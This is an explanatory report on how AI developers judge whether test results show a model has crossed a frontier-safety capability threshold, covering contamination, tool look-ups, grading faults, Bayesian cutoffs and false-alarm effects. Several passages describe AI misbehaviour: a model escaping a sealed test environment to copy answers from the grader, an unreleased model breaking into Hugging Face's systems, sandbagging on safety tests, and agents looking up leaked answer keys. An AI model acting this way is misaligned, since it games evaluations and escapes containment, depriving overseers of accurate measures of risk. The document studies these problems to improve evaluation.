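# Handling False Capability Alarms Under Frontier AI Safety Thresholds

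## Capability thresholds and the ways a test can cross one by mistake

In a frontier safety policy, a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model turns out to have one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have such a policy. Its core is a set of capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, a delay or a pause. One example is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

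Developers find out whether a model has reached a threshold mainly by testing it. A model can get an alarmingly high score because it looked up the answers, had seen the questions in training, or was graded incorrectly. An alarming score may therefore mean nothing. Acting on it could stall a product or research programme for weeks, but ignoring it could be disastrous if the capability is real.

An *alarm* is any test result or observation suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A *spurious alarm* is one caused by something other than the capability that the threshold describes. A *determination* is the developer's formal decision on whether the model has reached the threshold, and it may come days or weeks after the alarm.

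### How the policies work

The three policies use different terms but follow much the same sequence. The developer begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe, including who would do the harm, what stops them today, and what the model would change. It uses the threat model to set the capability threshold. It then runs evaluations to see how close the model is to the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. If it decides that the model has, it adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, closer monitoring, and tighter security around the model's weights (the files that make up the trained model, which a thief could run without any filters).

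OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the sequence most plainly. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model is at *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and at *Critical* if it opens a route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model is at High if it gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at Critical needs them during development. The framework calls for development of a Critical model to halt until OpenAI has specified those safeguards.

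To place a model on this scale, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance at which the model may have reached the capability. OpenAI acknowledges that these tests measure proxies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive". Deep dives are slower and can include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, or studies in a real laboratory. The committee makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

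That text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the announcement in August, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gave the company's reason, that the document no longer fits the systems it is building. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a companion document on new legal requirements, which kept the framework as the foundation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted its tests under the two levels in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card rates GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and High in the other two categories. OpenAI still released the model. Crossing a threshold brings obligations, which can include a ban on release but don't have to.

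Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is looser about tests. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and is still listed as the latest on the policy's web page, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 December. The policy has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and AI that automates research. Anthropic names no test scores that would decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it says it cannot yet give such detail in advance. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in which it argues from all the evidence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision in most cases.

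Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. Until February 2026, it committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. An alarm therefore commits the company to less than it used to, though it can still choose to pause.

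The main thresholds in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) are Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need for some path to severe harm. Google recently added lower "Tracked" levels for lesser but still significant risks. "Early warning evaluations" estimate how close a model is to a level, with alert thresholds meant to be triggered before the model reaches it. If Google's assessment puts a model below every level, Google considers it acceptable for further development and release. If the model has reached a level, Google weighs the risk that remains after mitigations.

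None of the three companies relies on a test score alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment", including judgment about how sound the test was. This is sensible, given how tests fail, but it also means a developer can always explain away a bad result.

### A score, a capability and a danger

News reports and even company statements tend to confuse three claims. The first is that a model got a certain result on one test on one day, such as 80% on laboratory troubleshooting. The second is that the model has a capability, such as leading a novice through making a pathogen, and most of the situations this covers are not in any test. The third is that people are now at greater risk, which also depends on who can use the model, what it refuses to do, and whether anyone with bad intentions is held back by lacking what the model supplies.

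SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that safeguards can change how dangerous a model is without changing its capability. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One early variant, with its system-level biological filters off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. The underlying capability was the same, but someone with access to the early variant could have got help that a customer could not.

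Google's framework makes the same distinction by assessing "inherent" risk, before mitigations, separately from "residual" risk. Capability thresholds concern inherent risk, so an alarm can be valid even if the released product would refuse to help. Refusals matter when judging whether the safeguards are good enough, which happens after deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold.

An error at any step of the sequence, not only in the test, can produce a misleading alarm. For example, a developer's threat model might assume that would-be attackers lack knowledge when they actually lack hands-on laboratory skill. A test that correctly finds this knowledge in a model will then set off an alarm, even though the model doesn't pose the danger the developer assumed.

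Alternatively, the threat model may be sound but the threshold badly placed. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later the company demoted this threshold to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for those safeguards. An accurate alarm under the old rule could therefore have triggered protections that the company later judged unnecessary. Anthropic also reworded its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Two careful people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

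The people who determine whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company waiting to release it, and they may give a convenient explanation too much credit, or too little if they remember a recent scandal. At the last step, an alarm may come before the matching safeguards exist, as OpenAI's 2025 text allowed for at the Critical level. The company can then only halt, which makes a mistaken alarm much more disruptive.

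### Three ways to get a spurious alarm

Most of the trouble, though, arises in the evaluation itself, and it has three main sources.

A *tool-access artefact* is a score raised by tools that let the model obtain the answer without using the skill being tested. For example, examiners might test troubleshooting by describing a failed laboratory procedure and asking the model what went wrong. A model with a web browser could find the forum thread the problem was taken from and copy the reply. Its score would then mostly measure its ability to search rather than to troubleshoot.

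A model can use tools in a test and still show the capability being tested. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity explicitly describes a "tool-augmented" model, so a model that finds a software flaw with the help of a debugger is showing the capability in question. The result is misleading if the tool replaced the skill rather than assisting it. The threshold's wording also affects what counts. If it concerns help beyond the tools of 2021, an answer that a search engine would have found in 2021 counts for little towards it.

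*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data. Suppose a developer writes fifty hacking puzzles, and a contractor posts worked solutions on a public website. Two years later, a new model trained on text from that website solves forty-five of them. When the developer alters the puzzles so that the old solutions no longer work, the model solves nine. An examiner could not have detected the problem from the original score, because recall and skill produce the same correct answers. Checking the logs for tool use would not have helped either, because the model needed no tools to recall the solutions.

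A *test error* is a fault in the tasks, the grading, the set-up or the statistics. For example, a grading script might count an attack as successful whenever the model's program finishes without crashing, so a program that does nothing would pass. If the model submits such programs because they pass, that is also reward hacking, which means gaining a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the intended task. Test errors can also raise a score without any exploitation, as when two lucky guesses on a ten-task test add twenty percentage points.

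The remedy depends on the cause. For a tool-access artefact, the developer can remove the tool or read the record of what the model did with it. Contamination requires new questions, and a test error requires fixing the test. A developer who says only that a result was "an artefact" has not said which of these checks would confirm it.

### When the score is void but the behaviour matters

A harder case arises when the score is worthless but the way the model obtained it is itself alarming. For example, a model might be asked to break into a practice server inside a sealed test environment. It misses the flaw that the examiners planted in the server but finds one in the environment, reaches the machine where the grading runs, and copies the answer from there. The result is void as a measure of the planted task, because the model did not do it. But the model did escape an environment that competent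 engineers had built to contain it, which is arguably more worrying than completing the task would have been.

The developer should discard the score as reward hacking but open a new alarm for the capability the model did show, which is the more important finding. OpenAI's framework lists this danger among the risks of High cyber capability: a model able to act at length without direction could get past sandboxing or monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

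While OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in 2026, the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is evidence about the model's hacking ability, whatever it scored on its official tasks and whether or not that score was valid.

### The four outcomes, and the mirror problem

Set what the test indicated against what the model can really do, and there are four possible outcomes.

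| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Missed capability | Correct all-clear |

An alarm is spurious if something other than the tested capability caused it, and false if the model lacks that capability. The alarm from the hacking puzzles was spurious because memory produced the score. But the model might still be a superb hacker that happened to remember these particular solutions, or one that would have solved the altered puzzles with better tools. In either case, the alarm would be true. A developer that finds the fault in a test learns that the evidence was bad, but still doesn't know whether the model has the capability, and so which column of the table applies.

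Safety policies exist to avoid the outcome in the lower left cell. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

A test can also make the opposite error to a false alarm and score a model below its real ability. One cause is weak elicitation, meaning too little effort, prompting or tooling to bring out the model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's update log that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason in writing before it answers. Refusals can also hide ability, which is why SecureBio's variants included one with no biological safeguards. The more troubling cause is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse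 in a safety test than it would in real use. OpenAI's framework proposes either using an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or making a conservative upper estimate of what the model could have scored. In any case, it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

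### Who has to prove what

A developer may be able to show that a model has reached a capability threshold, that it has not, or neither. Much of the argument over alarms is about what to do in the third case. A policy can require safeguards only once the developer has shown that the model reached the threshold, or it can adopt a *rule-out standard*, under which safeguards apply unless the developer can show that it has not.

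Anthropic adopted a rule-out standard in October 2024. Instead of specifying tests in advance, it began to require an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". A rule that requires proof of the capability lets a developer carry on when the evidence is unclear, even if it tested badly or not at all. Under a rule-out standard, unclear evidence is grounds for safeguards, so the developer has a reason to build tests good enough to clear its own model.

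OpenAI's 2025 text is more permissive on this point. If the automated test results stay below their indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. Anthropic's current policy is mixed, since its automated-research threshold is met only if the company determines that one of two conditions holds.

A rule-out standard gets harder to satisfy as models improve, whether or not any particular model is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, similar to what crossing the threshold would have required.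 If nearly every new model fails a standard, whether the standard is still worth having depends on how often the alarms are wrong and how burdensome the safeguards are.

The standard also affects what a developer may do after learning that an alarm was spurious. If safeguards are required only when the capability is proven, a fault in the test removes the proof, so the safeguards are no longer required. Under a rule-out standard, finding the fault leaves the developer not knowing whether the model has the capability, as before the test. The developer can call the capability disproven only after the model fails a sound test, with full elicitation, that a model with the capability would have passed. A developer that reports "not proven" as "disproven" forgoes safeguards without evidence that the model lacks the capability.

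Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take an alarm for a determination. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a notice dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI did not state that it believed the model met the threshold until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Until then there was an alarm but no determination, so anyone who reported in August that OpenAI had found Astra to be at the Critical level was wrong, even though OpenAI later reached that conclusion.

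## How much a positive test proves, and when it is worth acting on

An alarm makes it more likely that a model has reached a capability threshold, but often still not very likely. The size of the increase depends on how likely the capability was beforehand and how often the test flags models that lack it. Whether the developer should then pause, add safeguards or carry on also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

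Suppose that before any testing there is a 10% chance that a new model is over a threshold. The developer's test flags 90% of the models that are over it and wrongly flags 20% of those that aren't. No developer knows these figures so precisely for a real model.

### From a test result to a probability

Of 1,000 models in this position, about 100 would be over the threshold, and the test would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 180 of the 900 models under the threshold. Only 90 of the 270 flagged models would therefore be over the threshold, or one in three. It is easy to mistake the test's 90% detection rate for the chance that a flagged model is over the threshold.

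Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer using odds. Before the test, the odds that the model is over the threshold are 1 to 9. The test is 4.5 times as likely to flag a model over the threshold as one below it (90% divided by 20%). This number is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by it gives 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third.

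Now the developer runs a second test with the same error rates. We assume the tests are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on the other more likely. If the second result is also positive, the odds that the model is over the threshold rise to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If it is negative, the odds fall by a factor of eight to 1 to 16, or about 6%, because only 10% of models over the threshold test negative, compared with 80% of the rest. That is lower than the 10% the developer started with, because a negative result on this test is stronger evidence than a positive one.

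### The cutoff for acting

Call the probability that the model is over the threshold p. Let C_fp be the loss from acting needlessly (the cost of a false positive) and C_fn the loss from failing to act when the model is dangerous (a false negative). Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C_fp, and not acting has an expected loss of p × C_fn. Acting is better when the second number is larger, which happens when

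p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Doctors use a version of this rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer, who set the cutoff at 1 / (1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with C_fn and H with C_fp gives the same formula.

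Weather forecasters usually write the threshold for acting as C/L, the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss if it happens without protection. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this ratio to the fable. Answering a cry costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. Losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as 90% of his cries could then be false alarms.

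In the invented example, suppose that needless safeguards do 1 unit of harm and that leaving a dangerous model without them does 50. The cutoff for safeguards is then 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. A needless pause is more disruptive and does 10 units of harm. Weighed against the same harm of 50, the cutoff for pausing is 10/(10 + 50), or about 17%.

| Evidence so far | Chance that the model is over the threshold | Safeguards (cutoff 2%) | Pause (cutoff 17%) |
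|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | Yes | No |
| One negative | 1.4% | No | No |
| One positive | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| Two positives | 69% | Yes | Yes |
| A positive, then a negative | 6% | Yes | No |
| A positive, then two negatives | 0.8% | No | No |

The negative retest justifies ending the pause but not removing the safeguards. A developer that does both because "the retest cleared the model" is treating the remaining 6% chance that the model has the capability as if it were zero. Removing the safeguards would require another independent negative result.

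In the top row of the table, the safeguards are worth having at these costs before anyone runs a test, and only a negative result makes them unnecessary. This is a rule-out standard, and here it follows from the costs alone. Anthropic's decision to switch on extra safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 without proof of the capability has the same logic.

The retest also has to be good at catching models over the threshold. If weak elicitation means it would catch only half of them, a negative result leaves the probability that the model is over the threshold at 24% instead of 6%, and the pause should continue.

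The two cutoffs also affect each other, because C_fn for each action should include only the loss that action would prevent. Suppose the safeguards are already in place and would prevent 40 of the 50 units of harm. A pause can then prevent only the remaining 10, and a needless pause would cause a loss of 10, so the cutoff for pausing rises to 50%. One positive test would no longer justify a pause, so having good safeguards ready in advance is a reason to pause less often.

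Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula assumes the probability and the losses are independent, so it double-counts when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. Developers can make the same mistake with capability thresholds, since some refer to the risk of severe harm as well as to ability. If a developer lowers p because few attackers could use the model, and then lowers C_fn for the same reason, it counts the shortage of attackers twice.

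### Voting rules and spurious trips

A developer with several tests can decide in advance how many must come back positive before it acts. If the tests are independent and have the same error rates as in the example, the options compare as follows.

| Rule for acting | Models over the threshold caught | Other models wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged model is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test positive | 90% | 20% | 33% |
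| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 69% |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 23% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 51% |

If both tests must be positive, the rates multiply, so a dangerous model is flagged 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a harmless one 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If one positive is enough, the chances of a negative result multiply instead, so both tests miss a dangerous model only 1% of the time, but they both clear a harmless one only 64% of the time. If at least two of three tests must be positive, the detection rate is 97.2%, which is the chance of three positives (72.9%) plus the chance of exactly two (24.3%).

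With only two tests, the better rule depends on the action. Using the loss values above, pausing only when both tests are positive loses 1,310 units per 1,000 models, while pausing when either is positive loses 3,290. For safeguards, acting when either test is positive is better, because it loses 374 units while requiring both loses 986. Even skipping the tests and putting safeguards on every model would lose less than requiring both, at 900 units. If a third test adds little to the loss, requiring two positives out of three is better than both two-test rules for either action.

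Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for industrial plants face the same trade-off. Typically, a controller compares a sensor reading, such as pressure, with a limit and closes valves if the reading is too high. A *spurious trip* is a shutdown when nothing is wrong. Safety standards class it as a "safe failure" because the plant ends up in a safe state, and Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, complains that many engineers therefore ignore it. Ye argues that spurious trips still undermine safety, because operators who stop trusting a system may bypass it and every unnecessary restart is another opportunity for human error. IEC 61511, the standard for such systems in process plants, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips.

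A spurious trip can itself be a hazard. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of an airbag that goes off while someone is driving. The paper also separates faults inside the equipment from "false demands", such as reflected sunlight setting off a fire detector. Contamination is more like a false demand, because the test is working as designed but something other than the capability has set it off.

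Ye explains the trade-off with two shut-off valves placed one after the other on a pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the pipeline is safer than with one, but either can also close by mistake, so false shutdowns are twice as common. Lundteigen and Rausand summarize this as "The more safe, the more prone to spurious activations". Requiring two devices to agree has the opposite effect. Kenexis' *Comparison of voting arrangements in SIS* gives the example of a manager who prefers this arrangement because it is cheap and seldom trips by mistake, but doesn't know that it is twice as likely as a single device to fail in an emergency. In the table, requiring agreement likewise raises missed models from 10% to 19%. Two-out-of-three voting is the usual compromise, and Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* describes it as common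 in safety shutdown systems.

### Tests that fail together

All of this assumes independence, but redundant devices often fail for a shared reason. Engineers allow for this with a *beta factor*, the fraction of failures that affect every device at once. Ye's formula for two-out-of-three voting has one term for separate failures that happen to coincide and another for shared failures. In an invented example, each sensor gives a false signal once in ten years, a repair takes a day, and a tenth of the failures are shared. Voting then cuts false shutdowns from one every ten years to about one every hundred. Shared failures cause nearly all of those that remain, so adding a fourth or fifth sensor of the same kind would hardly help.

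The way a plant uses its sensors can also create a shared cause. *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021), a chemical engineering conference abstract, reports that some plants moved to two-out-of-three voting and then used the same three sensors to run the process, without really analysing the combination.

Failures probably overlap more often in AI tests than in sensors. A broken sensor gets repaired within days, so two separate breakdowns rarely coincide. Leaked test questions remain a problem until someone writes new ones, and until then they skew every test that uses them in the same direction.

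Suppose the second test in the example takes its questions from the same leaked website as the first and, as a result, wrongly flags 80% of the harmless models that the first test wrongly flagged. A second positive then raises the probability from 33% to only 36%, whereas a positive from an independent test would raise it to 69%. A negative is also less reassuring, because it lowers the probability only to 20%, which is still above the cutoff for a pause.

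Running the same questions again with a different agent framework (the software around the model) does not correct for contamination. *BenchChecker* (2026) re-scored the leading entries on two sets of bug-fixing tasks after removing contaminated ones. On one set, among entries built on the same underlying model, the relative drop in score differed by at most 3.3% between frameworks. The drops were also largest on hard tasks. On the other set, all ten leading entries lost more than 20% of their score on tasks that take one to four hours, but less than 10% on shorter ones. This is a problem for threshold tests, which have to rely on hard tasks to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one.

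New, secret questions are better, but they don't guarantee independence either. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and finds that a private test set addresses only one. Its categories are hard to apply, though, and two outside coders who used its manual agreed only weakly. A developer also can't settle the matter by searching for leaks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that no detection method covers every type of contamination and that some methods need access to the training data or the model's internal probabilities. It recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the access, not as proof that the training data were clean.

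### Repeated testing

Developers test many versions of a model on many tasks, and each test is another chance for a false alarm. In the example, a harmless model has a 20% chance of triggering an alarm on one test, so the chance of at least one alarm is 67% over five independent tests and 89% over ten. If any single positive can trigger a pause, a developer that tests thoroughly will pause often, even if its models are harmless.

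The same arithmetic can help a developer dismiss an alarm. A model that is over the threshold has a 10% chance of passing one test, but a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. A developer that retests until it gets a negative, and reports only that result, can clear almost any model. The correct method is to count every result. Two positives and a negative, in any order, give a 22% probability that the model is over the threshold, whereas the negative alone would give 1.4%.

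Trying different analyses of the same data has a similar effect to running new tests. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), language models analysed experiments from which the researchers had removed any real effect, so about 5% should have looked significant by chance. When the models could search for a better analysis over ten rounds while looking at the complete data, they reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model. When they had to fix each analysis before the next batch of data arrived, the figure fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%. Rerunning those same analyses on the complete data and picking the most significant result inflated the rate again. Committing to an analysis before seeing the data limited false positives, and a developer can do the same by settling the number of retests and the scoring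 before testing starts.

### Whose prior, and whose costs?

The results so far depend heavily on the 10% prior, and two honest experts could easily disagree about it. With a prior of 2%, one positive test gives a probability of 8%, which is enough to justify safeguards but not a pause. With a prior of 30%, the probability is 66% after a positive test and still 19% after a negative retest, which is high enough to keep the pause in place. A developer can base the prior on how close the previous model came to the threshold and how much the new one has improved, but setting it still takes judgment, and whoever sets it may decide the outcome.

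Vague thresholds, like Anthropic's for automated research, make such disagreements more likely. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company frameworks for leaving unclear whether a model must enable a novice or an expert to attack well-defended targets. The paper also objects to frameworks that compare each new model with earlier AI systems, because risk can then increase in steps that each look acceptable.

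The costs are even harder to settle. In discussing the thresholds that decide which companies need an audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some stakeholders will tolerate false positives more readily and others false negatives. With capability alarms, an obvious reason is that the developer pays for most of a needless pause, while the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous release. Suppose the developer in the example counts only a tenth of that harm. Its cutoff for pausing rises from 17% to 67%, and its cutoff for safeguards from 2% to 17%. It would then not pause after a single positive, and it would drop the safeguards after one negative retest. Checking its arithmetic would reveal no error, which is a good reason to write down the costs before an alarm occurs.

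People also weigh errors badly in the laboratory. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee asked subjects how much they would pay for warning signals of varying quality. The subjects did not fully allow for the cost of the error they should have expected most, which was false positives when the bad event was unlikely and false negatives when it was likely.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

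C_fp may also include a delayed harm. If people learn from false alarms to ignore alarms, each false alarm makes the next true one less useful. Most of the evidence on this comes from weather warnings, and it is mixed.

The strongest evidence for a "cry wolf" effect comes from casualty data. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, found a similar pattern across 127 Japanese municipalities in the floods of 2018. That result is limited because they had false-alarm figures only at the prefecture level,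 and the four prefectures may differ in other ways.

Surveys of what people do are less consistent. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people soon after tornado warnings and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. Yet the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the link. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between the actual false alarm rate and what people reported doing. People who *believed* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take shelter.

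Japanese studies of how common people believe false alarms to be disagree in much the same way. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, found no significant effect among 419 residents during a tropical storm. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people in another region and found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among people who reacted to a false alarm with positive feelings, such as pleasure or ease.

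*Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (University of Michigan, 2023) reports that air-raid alerts, together with government messaging, prevented up to 45% of casualties in the first months of the war, but that the alerts then became less effective. Either false alarms or exhaustion could explain the decline.

The effect is probably moderate and depends on the circumstances. How much of it carries over to AI companies is less clear. There, a small group of staff and executives sees one alarm after another while a product is waiting to be released. They are more like plant operators who bypass a nuisance trip than a family deciding whether to go down to the basement, so the weather studies may understate the problem.

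One response would be to reduce false alarms by raising the cutoff for warning. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that fewer people respond as false alarms become more common. In one case, with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, the best cutoff rose to about 30%, and using it cut the expected cost by more than half. But that case assumed that confident forecasts were fairly common and that false alarms only mildly put people off. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, raising the cutoff cut the expected cost by less than 5%. Evidence about dangerous capabilities is seldom conclusive, so a developer whose managers are sceptical might gain little from sounding fewer alarms.

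A developer could instead explain its alarms better. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism. Roulston and Smith recommend giving the probability itself and leaving the decision to whoever has to act. This can go wrong. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a post on an online forum, the boy announces a 5% chance of a wolf, none appears, and the villagers call him an alarmist. But if his estimate is right, no wolf should appear after nineteen in twenty such cries. In the invented example, two in three alarms are false even when the test works as designed. A developer can tell its staff to expect this rate before the first alarm, so that nobody mistakes the explanation for an excuse.

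## Scores that came from tools: browsing agents that found the answers

Evaluators can often tell when a model has copied a test answer from the web, because searches leave a record, and they can correct the score. Deciding what the corrected score means is harder, since people who misuse the model will also have web access.

OpenAI calls the problem "browsing-based contamination", but it comes from the model's access to tools, not from its training data. It can therefore affect even a test written after the model finished training.

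### Hacking puzzles with published solutions

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) has some of the most useful measurements. Deep research is an agent that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a report. OpenAI tested its hacking ability on more than 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a secret string called the flag. People who solve these challenges often post write-ups, and some of the write-ups include the flag.

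OpenAI ran the challenges with browsing on and off. For the offline runs, it checked that every challenge was still solvable and downloaded the necessary software in advance, because a missing file could otherwise have caused a low score. It then reviewed the browsing runs, removed those in which the model had found hints or flags for the challenge, and recalculated the scores.

| Challenges | 12 attempts, no browsing | 12 attempts, browsing | 1 attempt, browsing | 1 attempt, browsing, look-ups removed |
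|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With the look-ups removed, the one-attempt scores with and without browsing were within each other's margin of error. Browsing had apparently helped the model find answers but done little to improve its hacking.

The 12-attempt columns give the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in twelve attempts, which is the measure OpenAI compared with its thresholds. This measure magnifies the effect of look-ups, because the model has to find the write-up in only one attempt. If a model has a 10% chance of finding the flag online in each attempt, it has a 72% chance of finding it at least once in twelve.

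None of this set off an alarm. OpenAI's framework at the time had a Medium level below High, and deep research was the first model OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI noted that the model stayed below High even with every look-up counted. This kind of artefact is easy to deal with when the inflated score is under the cutoff, because removing the look-ups can only lower it further, though the model might still do better with stronger elicitation. An inflated score above the cutoff takes more work to resolve.

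Part of that work is deciding what counts as a look-up. Some deep research runs came across partial write-ups without looking for them. In others, the model searched for the solution but found write-ups of different challenges, which OpenAI did not count as contamination.

OpenAI gave a more explicit rule for ChatGPT agent, a July 2025 product that combined deep research with a terminal and a browser it could operate. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes how OpenAI scored it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. OpenAI blocked the domains where it had seen the model cheat before, but did not name them. A second model then examined everything the agent's tools returned. It flagged any page whose main purpose was to give the exact answer, such as a leaked answer key, but accepted any authoritative source "a diligent human might consult", even if it contained the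 answer. OpenAI marked the flagged attempts as wrong. Most of them involved problems whose exact solution was on several websites unrelated to the exam, so the rule probably also penalised some answers that ordinary research would have found.

For hacking, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) focuses on results without browsing. OpenAI had also switched to harder challenges, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower, so it reran its older models o3 and o4-mini on them for a fair comparison. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as those models.

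The same card includes a biology test that asks models to fix errors in published laboratory protocols, on which the median expert scores 42%. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for a version of o3 with browsing and without the usual refusals. After further efforts to remove contamination, that model scored below the median expert. If a developer had set its alert at the expert median, this small correction would have cleared the alarm.

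### When searching is the skill under test

BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, cannot be run offline because the model is supposed to search. A result is spurious only if the model finds a leaked answer instead of working the answer out from its sources.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that on 6 March, about a month after releasing the model, Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores because an improved detection system had flagged unintended solutions that the original one had missed. Anthropic made the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It ran the benchmark both with a single agent and with multiple agents, where a coordinating agent delegated the searching to others.

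| Model and set-up | Additional solutions flagged | What Anthropic did | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Reran them, 8 still correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
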